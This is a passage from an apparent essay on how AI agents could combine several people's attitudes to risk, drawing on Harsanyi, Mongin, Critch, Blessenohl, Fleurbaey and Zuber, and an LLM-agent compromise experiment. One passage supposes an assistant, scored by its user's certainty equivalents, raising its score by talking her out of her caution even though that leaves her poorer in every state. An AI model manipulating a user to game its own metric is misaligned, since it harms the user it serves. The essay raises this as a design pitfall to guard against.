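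Hayashi offers two other ways to avoid the dictatorship. One is to accept that people's risk attitudes matter even when there is no risk, for example when a government decides how to divide a fixed sum. The other is to stop treating risk attitudes as a matter of taste for which each person is responsible, which makes ex ante Pareto questionable even when people agree about the odds. He thinks theories of risk sharing don't solve the problem, because they assume an efficient division and then describe a group's attitude to its total income. Ann and Ben's combined tolerance falls whenever each of them becomes more cautious, but it can be used only to rank totals, not to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

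### Groups that talk it over

A group could discuss a risk and form its own attitude, instead of using a formula to combine the attitudes its members already have. In 1961 James Stoner tested this by asking participants to advise imaginary people. In one problem, an engineer with a secure job could move to a new company that might fail, and participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the move. They answered alone, then discussed the problems in groups and agreed on answers. The groups generally recommended more risk than their members had alone, an effect psychologists called the risky shift.

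Later experiments found that groups became more cautious on some problems, such as whether a couple with serious disagreements should marry. Psychologists came to see both shifts as examples of group polarization, in which discussion moves people further in the direction they already favoured. This makes it hard to treat the result of a discussion as the population's attitude. If a developer divided its users into panels, discussion could make a slightly bold panel very bold and a slightly cautious one very cautious.

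One early explanation was that people take more risks when they share responsibility, but this doesn't explain why some groups become more cautious. Another is that most of the new arguments people hear support the side the group already favours. People may also compare themselves with others and want to be a little ahead of them. CFA UK's *Group polarisation and risky decisions* suggests that the prevailing culture sets the direction of the shift, so the same company could become bolder about business and more careful about safety.

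In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz, Debraj Ray and Ronny Razin explained choice shifts without assuming that group members persuade one another. A member's vote matters only if it changes the outcome, so she is choosing between two prospects that both include whatever the group will do if her vote makes no difference. This common part doesn't affect the choice of an expected utility maximiser, but it can affect the choice of someone with the preferences that Allais described. Eliaz, Ray and Razin showed that one form of Allais's paradox is equivalent to a particular pattern of choice shifts.

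Under Buchak's formula, a person's vote can depend on what the group will otherwise choose. Suppose a voter values every pound equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². On her own, she is indifferent between £64 for certain and an 80% chance of £100, since 0.8² × 100 = 64. In the group, her vote has a 20% chance of being decisive. If the group will otherwise take the gamble, voting for the gamble is worth £64 to her and voting for the sure sum is worth £59.90. If the group will otherwise take the sure sum, the values are reversed. She follows the group in both cases because opposing it would add uncertainty about which option she gets. Her risk attitude is the same in both cases, so an agent that inferred it from her vote would make a mistake.

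Discussion can still help people avoid errors. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group Decision Rules and Group Rationality under Risk*, separated the effects of talking from those of voting, under both majority and unanimity rules. Talking had an effect only in tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, and that effect was always to make choices more rational. In tasks that called for judgement, only the voting procedure affected choices, and it did not always improve them. So a group may be good at checking whether one option is better in every respect, but this doesn't settle how much risk it should take.

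### Language models in pairs

AI agents may also have to agree with each other on how much risk to take, for example when two assistants plan a trip for users with different risk attitudes. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested paired agents on a task that 764 people had already done in pairs. Each participant chose among nine locations, and a location earned them the square of its number in points, from 1 to 81. A predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and participants lost 10 points if attacked. They learned the danger by playing 120 rounds alone, then played 60 rounds with a partner. In the paired rounds, each partner privately chose a location, and both went to the midpoint, rounded up.

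The researchers created 800 agents from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and gave each a short description of its attitude to risk. Like people, the agents moved towards their partners. But in human pairs the bolder partner moved further (about 0.54 of a location, against 0.34 for the cautious one), whereas among the agents the cautious partner moved further (0.67 against 0.36). People also adjusted when their partner had just moved, but the researchers detected no such response in the agents. An average of both partners' positions would look like compromise in either case, so it would not reveal these differences.

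Like any average, the midpoint rule gives participants a reason to exaggerate. A bold player can offset a cautious partner by choosing a higher location than she wants. In the researchers' model of the choices, about 18% of people and 25% of agents moved away from where they expected their partner to go. The boldest agents showed little sign of polarization when they played with each other, and their average choice fell slightly, from 7.18 to 6.93. But the partners couldn't talk, so the task didn't test the effect of discussion.

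The cautious agents may have given up more because of how the researchers described them. Agents told to prefer the safe option stayed at location 1 in every round, so the researchers didn't use those descriptions in the paired task. The agents they labelled "averse" had instead been told to weigh gains and losses evenly and that the best choice has the highest average payoff. These agents played cautiously alone and earned about half as many points as the bold ones. Once a bold partner had drawn them to higher locations, they could see that those locations paid more, and their instructions then required them to move forward. A user who had asked for real caution might not want her agent to compromise so readily.

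## Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences

A group could combine its members' preferences about risk in countless ways, and the midpoint rule is only one of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that a few apparently mild conditions rule out almost all of them:

1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility.
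2. The group's ranking also follows expected utility theory.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities, and so does whoever chooses for the group.
4. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

Under these conditions, the group's utility W must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The fourth condition by itself allows negative weights. The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers one prospect to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody thinks it is worse.

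According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, but later authors supplied sound proofs. The main idea is to list the expected utility a prospect gives each person. If two prospects have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two, and the group's is halfway between its own two values. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way, so the group's utility must take that form.

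Some researchers working on aligning AI systems with human wishes rely on this theorem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that they require the system to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and conclude that it should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

### How the weights fix the group's caution

Suppose Rosa's utility for money is √x and Tom's is x, where x is in units of £10,000, so each has a utility of 0 for nothing and 1 for £10,000. A coin toss will give each of them £10,000 or give them both nothing. Rosa finds this as good as a sure £2,500, and Tom finds it as good as a sure £5,000. If Rosa's weight is w and Tom's is 1 − w, the group's certainty equivalent is the sure payment x to each person that solves w√x + (1 − w)x = ½.

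| Rosa's weight | Group's certainty equivalent, per person | Rosa's share if the group divides a sure £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | £4,440 | £280 |
| 0.50 | £3,820 | £2,500 |
| 0.75 | £3,150 | £10,000 |

A designer who wants the group to be more cautious can give Rosa more weight. But the same weights determine how the group divides money when there is no risk, so raising Rosa's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 also gives her the whole £10,000.

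The designer might instead keep equal weights and add caution by maximising the average square root of the total utility. This breaks the fourth condition. Rosa and Tom are each indifferent between the coin toss and a sure payment of £2,500 to Rosa and £5,000 to Tom, but the designer's rule gives the toss a value of about 0.71 and the sure payments a value of 1. If the prize rose slightly, Rosa and Tom would both prefer the toss, but the rule would still rank the sure payments higher.

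The group's risk attitude also depends on who receives the money. With equal weights, the best way to divide any total above £2,500 is to give Rosa £2,500 and Tom the rest. Changes in the total then affect only Tom, who is risk neutral, so the group is risk neutral about them too. The group is cautious about the coin toss only because the toss pays both people the same amount.

### Where the weights come from

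The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utility. If we set Rosa's and Tom's utilities to 1 at £1 million instead of £10,000, equal weights on the new scale correspond to a weight of about 0.91 for Rosa on the old one. The group's certainty equivalent for the coin toss then falls from £3,820 to about £2,730, although neither person's preferences have changed. A developer who rescales every user's utilities to run from 0 to 1 is therefore deciding how cautious the agent will be.

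Harsanyi had proposed a way to obtain equal weights two years earlier, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). An impartial observer ranks social arrangements as though she had an equal chance of being each member of society. In the later version of the argument, she would have that person's preferences as well as their position, so when she imagines being Rosa, she ranks outcomes as Rosa does. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks arrangements by the average of everyone's utilities.

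Rawls rejected both the equal chances and the use of expected utility. Buchak's veil of ignorance keeps the equal chances but replaces expected utility. Critics also doubt that anyone can imagine having another person's preferences while remaining the one who judges. Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that the observer needs a risk attitude of her own to compare a chance of being Rosa with a chance of being Tom, and that another impartial observer could have a different one. The question of whose risk attitude to use therefore remains.

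### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi thought both results supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total or average welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices under risk and need not measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. Her utilities must satisfy:

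½U(1000) + ½U(0) > U(500)

This rearranges to:

U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0)

The second line only restates the first, which is about a gamble, so it doesn't show that the second $500 would benefit her more than the first $500. The logarithms of her utilities (if the utilities are all positive) would represent the same preferences, and using them could reverse the second inequality. For example, utilities of 1, 2 and 3.5 for nothing, $500 and $1,000 would become about 0, 0.69 and 1.25, so the second $500 would seem to benefit her less than the first. We use U instead of its logarithm because U lets us calculate with averages, but that is no evidence that U measures how well off she is. Many welfare economists accepted Sen's objection, especially after John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991.

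The objection affects how much money Rosa gets. Suppose she values every pound as much as Tom does but dislikes gambling. The square root still describes her choices, so with equal weights she gets only £2,500 of a sure £10,000. Her attitude to gambling determines her share even though no gamble is involved. With the same weights and a total of £1,000, she would get all of it, which is no easier to justify.

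Mongin and Pivato reply that critics often go from saying that these utilities might not measure welfare to saying that they don't. Several sets of extra axioms would make them measure welfare, and we would have to judge each set on its merits. A more modest reply is to transform each person's utility before adding. This gives up Harsanyi's sum but keeps the useful property that trade-offs between Rosa and Tom don't depend on how well off everyone else is.

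These replies matter most to someone who wants to defend utilitarianism. Whatever the utilities measure, an agent that satisfies the four conditions must still maximise some weighted sum of them. But Sen's objection means that its designer can't justify the weights just by calling them equal. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids adding utilities by adapting voting methods, which use only people's rankings, to choose an agent's policy. Other critics accept that the sum measures total welfare but object that it ignores whether people had fair chances.

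### When people disagree about the odds

The third condition is easy to overlook because Harsanyi worked with gambles whose probabilities are given, whereas in most real decisions people have to form their own. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem then becomes an impossibility result. Suppose two people and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and the group respects ex ante Pareto. If the two people agree about at least one pair of prospects but have different utilities, they must have identical probabilities.

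Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 60% chance of a wet winter and Tom thinks there is a 40% chance. If the group adds their expected utilities with equal weights, it multiplies Rosa's utility in a wet winter by 0.6 and Tom's by 0.4, so one unit for Rosa counts as much as 1.5 units for Tom. In a dry winter the factors are reversed, and one unit for Rosa counts as much as two thirds of a unit for Tom. But an expected utility maximiser of the kind Mongin assumes must value outcomes in the same way whatever the weather, so it can't weigh Rosa's utility against Tom's differently in wet and dry winters.

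Relaxing expected utility theory doesn't remove the problem if the group still satisfies statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is better in every possible state. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people who may be unable to compare some options, and finds that even slight differences in how they perceive the uncertainty can force a planner to follow only one person's preferences.

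Many economists respond by questioning ex ante Pareto. Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a water policy would give Rosa 20 units of utility and take 10 from Tom if the winter is wet, and do the reverse if it is dry. Rosa thinks a wet winter is 60% likely, while Tom thinks a dry one is 60% likely, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and supports the policy. If the loss were 25 instead of 10, each would still expect to gain 2, although their total utility would be certain to fall by 5.

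Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the group should respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. People disagree on those probabilities for the water policy, so the group may reject it. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities.

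Mongin and Pivato show that this proposal can go wrong when people have different information. In their example, two people start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three states. One learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second state a probability of about 4% and the other remaining state about 96%. Option g pays 100 in the first and third states, and option g′ pays 100 in the second. Both people think g has about a 96% chance of paying, so the proposal requires the group to choose g. But together their information rules out the first and third states, so g pays nothing. An agent that can talk to both people should combine their evidence instead of averaging their conclusions.

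### An agent that settles its principals' bets

The mathematician Andrew Critch took the opposite approach. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps ex ante Pareto and lets the exchange rate between principals change. He considers two principals who agree on a policy for a shared machine before it starts work. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one of them, by her own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Critch proved that, after any series of observations, such a policy must choose whatever maximises:

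w₁·P₁(observations)·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂(observations)·E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ is the probability that the first principal's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed. The machine estimates each principal's expected utility using her own beliefs, updated on the observations, and shifts weight toward the principal whose beliefs better predicted those observations. If both principals have the same beliefs, the weights never shift and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

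In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see green. Sharing the cake gives each of them 20, but if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights on their utilities can give both of them an expected 27, but weights that shift towards whoever was right can. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving it all to Alice scores 27 and sharing it scores 20.

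Alice and Bob's attitudes to risk limit how much they want to bet. Each values the first half of the cake at 20 and the second at 10. If each were 60% sure of being right, betting for the whole cake would be worth 18 to each, so they would rather share it and get 20 each. But small disagreements can build up. If Alice gave a 60% chance to each of ten independent events, Bob gave each 40%, and all ten happened, her weight relative to his would grow by a factor of about 58.

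*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that this kind of policy could make shared AI systems more attractive, even to rival nations that might otherwise race to build their own. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built and tested a simple agent of this kind on a grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked, while the other wanted goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes, and the second principal's estimate of her future reward fell sharply. When moves could fail, the first one did, and the first principal's weight dropped to zero. The researchers worried that a losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation.

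Critch recognised other limits. Giving one principal everything is also Pareto optimal, so the result doesn't establish a fair starting point. Principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or utilities. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should learn from his beliefs before betting against them.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) found that weights must also shift when principals differ in patience. In its example, an agent adds up the value of play and the value of work. Play loses half its value with each day of delay, and work loses a tenth. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the agent replans each morning with the same weights, it chooses that plan every day and never works. To carry out the original plan, it has to remember that time has passed and give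 play less weight than before.

Pitis also objects that the policy Critch and his colleagues propose is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than its principals, and suggests first trying to bring the principals' probabilities closer together. The cake example supports his objection, because the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing would produce 40. The agreement to bet is therefore a case of spurious unanimity. If the robot already has good evidence about how its sensors will see the cake, telling Alice and Bob before they agree would remove most of their reason to bet.

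## Why differing risk attitudes cannot all be respected at once

Alice and Bob's bet over the cake looks suspicious because they can't both be right about the odds. But people who agree about the odds can also unanimously prefer an option that seems worse, because they differ in how much risk they are willing to take.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system assigns treatments to two patients, Ann and Bob, who have the same strain of a disease. The strain is equally likely to be either of two. One treatment is reliable, and the other works very well or very badly depending on the strain. Option G gives Ann the risky treatment and Bob the reliable one. Option H swaps the treatments, but this causes a short delay that lowers each patient's welfare by 0.1 units.

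| Option | Strain 1 (Ann, Bob) | Strain 2 (Ann, Bob) | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 11, 5 | 1, 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| H | 4.9, 10.9 | 4.9, 0.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The units measure how good each result is for the patient, on the same scale for both patients and regardless of their attitudes to risk. Ann's utility is the logarithm of her welfare, so a gamble between 11 and 1 is worth √(11 × 1) ≈ 3.3 to her, and she prefers H. Bob is risk neutral and prefers H because it raises his average from 5 to 5.9. The case doesn't depend on the logarithm, because Ann would make the same choice if she instead had Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² and valued her gamble at 3.5.

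Four principles that each look hard to deny now conflict:

1. Anonymity: swapping who gets which outcome doesn't change how good a result is for the group. Under strain 1, G gives 11 to Ann and 5 to Bob, which is as good as 5 to Ann and 11 to Bob. Under strain 2, G's result is as good as 5 to Ann and 1 to Bob.
2. More welfare for everyone is better. These swapped results give each patient 0.1 more than H does, so G has the better result under either strain.
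3. Statewise dominance: since G does better under either strain, it is better than H.
4. Ex ante Pareto: since both patients prefer H, it is better than G.

Mongin and Pivato explain that when probabilities are given, one can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved. The conflict between the two returns if we also require anonymity about welfare, even though Ann and Bob agree about the odds.

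The waste can be much larger than 0.1. If the delay reduced each patient's welfare by 0.9, H would give Ann 4.1 and Bob either 10.1 or 0.1. Both would still prefer H, although their total welfare would certainly fall by 1.8.

### How general the conflict is

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl published the general result in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020). If people have fixed and differing risk attitudes, no group ranking can satisfy ex ante Pareto, statewise dominance and what Blessenohl calls Constant Anonymity. Constant Anonymity treats two outcomes as equally good if they differ only in which people have which welfare levels. Cibinel restates these conditions in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (2024).

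If Ann and Bob have different risk attitudes, there will normally be two prospects, p and q, such that Ann prefers q and Bob prefers p. Both then prefer the option that gives q to Ann and p to Bob over the option that gives p to Ann and q to Bob, so ex ante Pareto implies that the first option is better. But in every state, the two options produce the same welfare levels with the names swapped. Anonymity makes the results equally good in each state, so statewise dominance makes the options equally good, which contradicts ex ante Pareto. The loss of 0.1 in the hospital case isn't needed for the proof, but it shows that we can't resolve the conflict by using people's preferences only to break ties.

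Earlier versions of the conflict were mainly a problem for people who give extra weight to the worse off. According to Cibinel, the results of Blessenohl, Ittay Nissan-Rozen (2020) and Bradley (2022) show that it also affects those who evaluate outcomes by adding up welfare. The hospital case illustrates this, because total welfare is 16 or 6 under G and 15.8 or 5.8 under H.

Giving everyone the same risk attitude doesn't always help. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the risk function r(p) = p². There is an 89% chance that Ann will get 10 and Bob 0 whatever the system does. In the remaining 11% of cases, one of them gets 10 for certain, and the other has a 10 in 11 chance of getting 14 and otherwise gets nothing.

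- With the sure 10, Ann is certain of 10 overall. With the gamble, her prospect is worth about 9.84 to her.
- With the sure 10, Bob's prospect is worth 0.121 to him. With the gamble, it is worth 0.14.

Both want Ann to have the sure 10 and Bob to have the gamble, but swapping the two prospects would produce the same welfare levels in every state. These are the preferences Allais described, and they create a conflict between two people with the same risk attitude. Bradley's *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* belongs to a line of work showing that conditions like these lead back to expected utility theory. Nebel's objection to Buchak also involved two people with the same risk attitude.

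Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar problem that involves no conflict between people. They ask how well off someone is, given her prospect and her risk attitude, and propose three principles. First, statewise dominance applies to comparisons between people with different risk attitudes as well as between options. Second, when a person's risk attitude is held fixed, the evaluation follows her own preferences. Third, two people who rank sure outcomes the same way are equally well off with the same sure outcome, even if their risk attitudes differ.

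To see why these are incompatible, take a cautious person who is indifferent between two gambles and a bold person who prefers the first. Whatever happens, the first gamble leaves the two people equally well off, so by dominance it is equally good for both of them. The same is true of the second gamble. Since the two gambles are equally good for the cautious person, they must also be equally good for the bold person, which contradicts the bold person's preference for the first. Fleurbaey and Zuber also prove a version for groups in which everyone is equally well off in every state, so the conflict doesn't depend on inequality.

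Cibinel shows that respecting people's risk attitudes can also make a fixed ranking of outcomes impossible. In his example, two people have a moderate illness and a welfare of 0. The first medicine will completely cure one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and raise that person's welfare to 10. The second will certainly raise both to 5. If both people are bold, they prefer the first medicine, so respecting their preference means ranking 10 for one and 0 for the other above 5 for each. If both are cautious, they prefer the second, so the same two distributions of welfare must be ranked the other way.

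He takes this as an argument against welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in evaluating outcomes. It is also a problem for a developer who scores outcomes by one fixed formula and uses the same agent in different communities. However well the developer measures welfare, the agent will override the unanimous preference of either the bold community or the cautious one.

### Choosing what nobody wants

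One option is to choose G and override the patients' shared preference. This suits people who want agents to maximise average total welfare, and anyone else who judges a policy by its results. Designers who consider the outcomes of all their machines together, as in Thoma's moral proxy problem, have a similar reason to choose G.

Anyone who chose G would have to tell Ann and Bob that they had rejected an option worth 1.6 units more to her and 0.9 more to him, to make the pattern of results 0.1 better for each position. The usual excuses for overriding people don't apply, because Cibinel limits ex ante Pareto to cases in which everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and has coherent and reasonable preferences. If Ann and Bob each had an AI assistant, the two assistants would readily agree to swap the treatments, so a system committed to G would have to stop them.

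The best defence of overriding Ann and Bob is that they agree for opposite reasons. Ann wants H because it removes a risk from her, and Bob wants it because it gives him a risk with a better average outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that this could count as spurious unanimity if cautious people think mainly about threats and bold people mainly about opportunities. But opposite reasons don't always make an agreement suspect. Buyers and sellers usually have opposite reasons for trading, and unlike the people who disagreed about the weather, neither Ann nor Bob has to be mistaken. Fleurbaey and Zuber themselves call it quite disrespectful to ignore risk attitudes without a reason to distrust them. An evaluator who assumed risk neutrality would also greatly overestimate how well off a very cautious person is when she faces a large risk.

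A designer who gives up ex ante Pareto still can't rank options freely. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, show that if a group's ranking satisfies weak dominance principles for risks and for individuals, together with some other axioms, it must add up separate contributions from different people and different states. The ranking must therefore follow expected utility theory, even though no axiom directly requires this.

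### Choosing what is bound to turn out worse

Someone committed to following each person's risk attitude can choose H and give up statewise dominance. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that, in their framework, the only type of evaluation left replaces each person's gamble with its certainty equivalent and then compares those sure amounts without considering risk attitudes. In the hospital case, G becomes 3.3 for Ann and 5 for Bob, while H becomes 4.9 and 5.9, so H is clearly better. People who care about equality in individuals' prospects, rather than in final results, also tend to make this choice. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey calls their view ex ante egalitarianism.

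The drawback is that the system will predictably reverse its choice if it gets the chance. Suppose it chooses H but can still reverse the swap after a test identifies the strain, with a loss of 0.05 to each patient. If the test finds strain 1, reversing gives Ann 10.95 and Bob 4.95, which is a better pattern than H's 4.9 and 10.9. If it finds strain 2, reversing gives Ann 0.95 and Bob 4.95, which is again better than H's 4.9 and 0.9. The system therefore reverses the swap whatever the test finds, and both patients end up 0.05 worse off than if it had chosen G from the start.

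A firm commitment not to reverse the swap would prevent this loss. But the system would then have to carry out the plan even though, by its own standards, reversing the swap would improve the result. Ann would presumably want it to keep to the plan under strain 2, and Bob would under strain 1. Keeping to what they both agreed seems less strange for an agent that acts on people's instructions than for an official responsible only for results.

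Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example with a result that is harder to accept. A cautious person with square-root utility has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000. A risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The cautious person will have more money whatever happens, but her certainty equivalent is only 22,500, while the risk-neutral person's is 23,000. This method therefore rates the cautious person as worse off.

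Suppose an education programme could turn the first person into the second. The programme is worthwhile when measured by certainty equivalents, even though it is sure to leave her poorer. An AI assistant that used certainty equivalents to measure how well it served its user could improve its score by talking her out of her caution, even if doing so cost her money in every state. To prevent this, the designer would have to use the risk attitude the user had before the assistant influenced her. Fleurbaey and Zuber think dropping statewise dominance is probably the least attractive way to resolve their puzzle.

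### Letting risk attitudes count after the event

We can also respect Ann and Bob's preference without accepting an option that is worse in every state, by letting risk attitudes affect how we value outcomes. The aggregation theorem requires this if we use utilities derived from people's gambles. Cibinel reports that Marc Fleurbaey strengthened the theorem by dropping the assumption that the group follows expected utility theory. If individuals follow the theory, then under weak assumptions ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance are enough to make the group add up their utilities.

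Suppose Bob's utility is his welfare and Ann's is five times the logarithm of her welfare, so that small gains in welfare count equally when both have a welfare of 5. Under strain 1, G scores 17.0 and H scores 18.8. Under strain 2, G scores 5.0 and H scores 8.8. H is now better under both strains, and both patients want it.

This scale violates anonymity because the score depends on who gets which level. Giving 11 to Bob and 5 to Ann scores 19.0, whereas giving 11 to Ann and 5 to Bob scores 17.0. If the available levels are 1 and 5, it is much better on this scale for Ann to have the 5. As when Rosa and Tom divided a sure sum, risk attitudes affect who benefits even when nothing is at risk. The cautious person gets priority when the alternative is very bad for her, and the bolder person gets priority for the largest benefits.

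One way to defend this is to deny that the original units measured welfare. If someone's risk attitude affects how good or bad an outcome is for her, then 11 for Ann and 11 for Bob are not equal benefits. On a related view, people value chances for their own sake, so exposure to an unwanted risk makes Ann's result worse for her. Haim Cohen and colleagues (2022) use this view to answer Nissan-Rozen's version of the conflict.

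Cibinel tests both views with a question. If you cared only about how well off someone in pain was, would you rather learn that he is risk seeking and in more pain, or risk averse and in less? Cibinel thinks you should obviously hope for less pain, but on either view some difference in risk attitude would make up for the extra pain. The objection seems right against the first view but is less convincing against the second, because a person could reasonably mind both the pain and having been exposed to a risk he never wanted.

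Anyone who includes risk attitudes in a measure of welfare must also decide whether caution makes a person count as better or worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber favour a scale on which a cautious person is always worse off than a bold one in the same situation, even if both have been lucky. They contrast this with a scale proposed by Matthew Adler, on which more cautious people appear better off in situations that fall between two reference situations. People's choices among gambles fit both scales equally well.

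Another defence keeps the original measure of welfare but allows the group to give people's welfare different weights. Cibinel calls this the Risk-Priority View and asks whether anyone can justify letting risk attitudes matter when there is no risk. One possible justification compares general rules instead of single decisions. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In the bad one, Ann and a risk-seeking person, Cara, are both at a welfare of 1, and an agent can raise one of them to 3. In the good one, they are both at 8, and the agent can raise one of them to 10. If a coin decides who benefits each time, each person has equal chances of 1, 3, 8 and 10. If the agent helps Ann in the bad situation and Cara in the good one, Ann gets 3 or 8 and Cara gets 1 or 10. Each person's average is 5.5 under either rule, but Ann prefers her narrower range and Cara her wider one.

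That makes the priority less arbitrary, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts ex ante Pareto, because it relies on what people would agree to before they know their situation. If the bad situation arises, Cara is left at 1 because of her attitude to risk, not because of any risk she chose to take.

An agent could instead treat Ann and Bob equally when nothing is at risk but care how an outcome came about. Cibinel's earlier article, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), proposed resolving Blessenohl's dilemma by taking account of the complaints people would have about a choice. In the hospital case, if G leaves Ann at 1, she can complain that the system exposed her to a gamble she didn't want. If H leaves Bob at 0.9, he has no such complaint, because he preferred this gamble to the safe treatment. G's results are then no longer clearly better, because they come with complaints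 that H's don't.

This fits the way people usually talk about consent, but the complaints have to be weighed against welfare. Cibinel describes an extreme version, the Unanimity Rule, on which an outcome is better whenever everyone preferred the act that produced it. If everyone chose a gamble and it ruined them all, the rule would rank that outcome above one in which they had refused the gamble and were thriving. A more moderate version has a smaller problem of the same kind. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that, given a common continuity assumption, a theory that ranks outcomes with identical welfare differently must sometimes prefer an outcome in which everyone is worse off. According to Cibinel, Mogensen concludes from results like Blessenohl's that the reasons for respecting people's preferences under risk don't fit consequentialism at all.

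### One attitude for everyone

If the system applied a single attitude to both patients, it would never rank H above G. With risk neutrality, G is worth 6 to Ann and 5 to Bob, while H is worth 4.9 and 5.9. With Ann's logarithmic attitude, G is worth 3.3 and 5, while H is worth 4.9 and 3.1. G has the better pattern of values in both cases, and would under any single attitude that prefers higher welfare, because H swaps the two patients' prospects and reduces each by 0.1. As long as the shared attitude follows expected utility theory, adding up everyone's utilities satisfies all four principles.

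The shared attitude could be risk neutrality, a cautious default or the population's average, and the conflict is no reason to prefer any of them over the others. But a shared attitude with a curved risk function, such as r(p) = p², creates the further conflict described above, which counts against it.

But the patients still prefer H. Using a single attitude removes the contradiction only if ex ante Pareto is stated in terms of that attitude instead of the patients' own preferences, and that change needs a justification. One possible justification is that only one attitude to risk in welfare is rational, so at least one patient is mistaken. Cibinel mentions a defence of risk neutrality by Zhao (2021) but notes that it covers only certain cases. Without such an argument, applying one attitude to everyone has the same drawback as overriding their preferences, although it may be easier to administer.

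### Which decisions create the conflict

An assistant whose decisions affect only one user doesn't face Blessenohl's problem, since there is nobody to swap outcomes with. It can follow her risk attitude without choosing an option that is worse in every state. It faces Fleurbaey and Zuber's puzzle only if it compares how well off she would be with different risk attitudes, as it might when planning many years ahead or when its advice could change her attitude.

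The conflict also can't arise in this form when everyone shares the same fate. If a regulator must choose one safety standard, and each option leaves Ann and Bob as well off as each other in every state, they may still disagree about which to adopt. But if they both prefer one standard to another, the one they prefer is never worse in every state.

This conflict can arise when one decision gives different people different risks, as when an agent assigns treatments to patients, divides a family's investments or decides which of several towns gets an untested flood barrier. It arises whenever everyone prefers option A but, in every state, the worst-off person under option B does better than the worst-off person under A, the second worst-off under B does better than the second worst-off under A, and so on. The options don't have to be mirror images of each other.

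It is less clear whether the conflict arises when separate decisions are made for separate users. Suppose Ann's assistant offers her 4.9 for sure or a gamble between 11 and 1, while Bob's offers him 5 for sure or a gamble between 10.9 and 0.9. If each assistant follows its user's risk attitude, the combined result is H. Neither assistant has done anything wrong by its user's standards, and neither could have produced G alone, but a developer who controls both could have. If separate coins decide the two gambles, G no longer has the better result in every state, but it still gives the same chances of slightly better patterns of welfare. The developer therefore faces the conflict if it is responsible for the combined results, but not if its only duty is to serve each user separately.

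Anonymity also requires a common scale of welfare, which few real systems have, since most measure money, test scores or user ratings. People have much less reason to accept anonymity for money, because £5,000 may matter far more to Ann than to Bob. If Ann is cautious only because extra money is worth less to her the more she has, selling her gamble to Bob can be better in every state, measured by what the money is worth to each of them. An agent that sees only sums of money and past choices therefore can't tell whether it is arranging sensible insurance or an exchange that wastes welfare in every state.

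## Fair chances and fair outcomes

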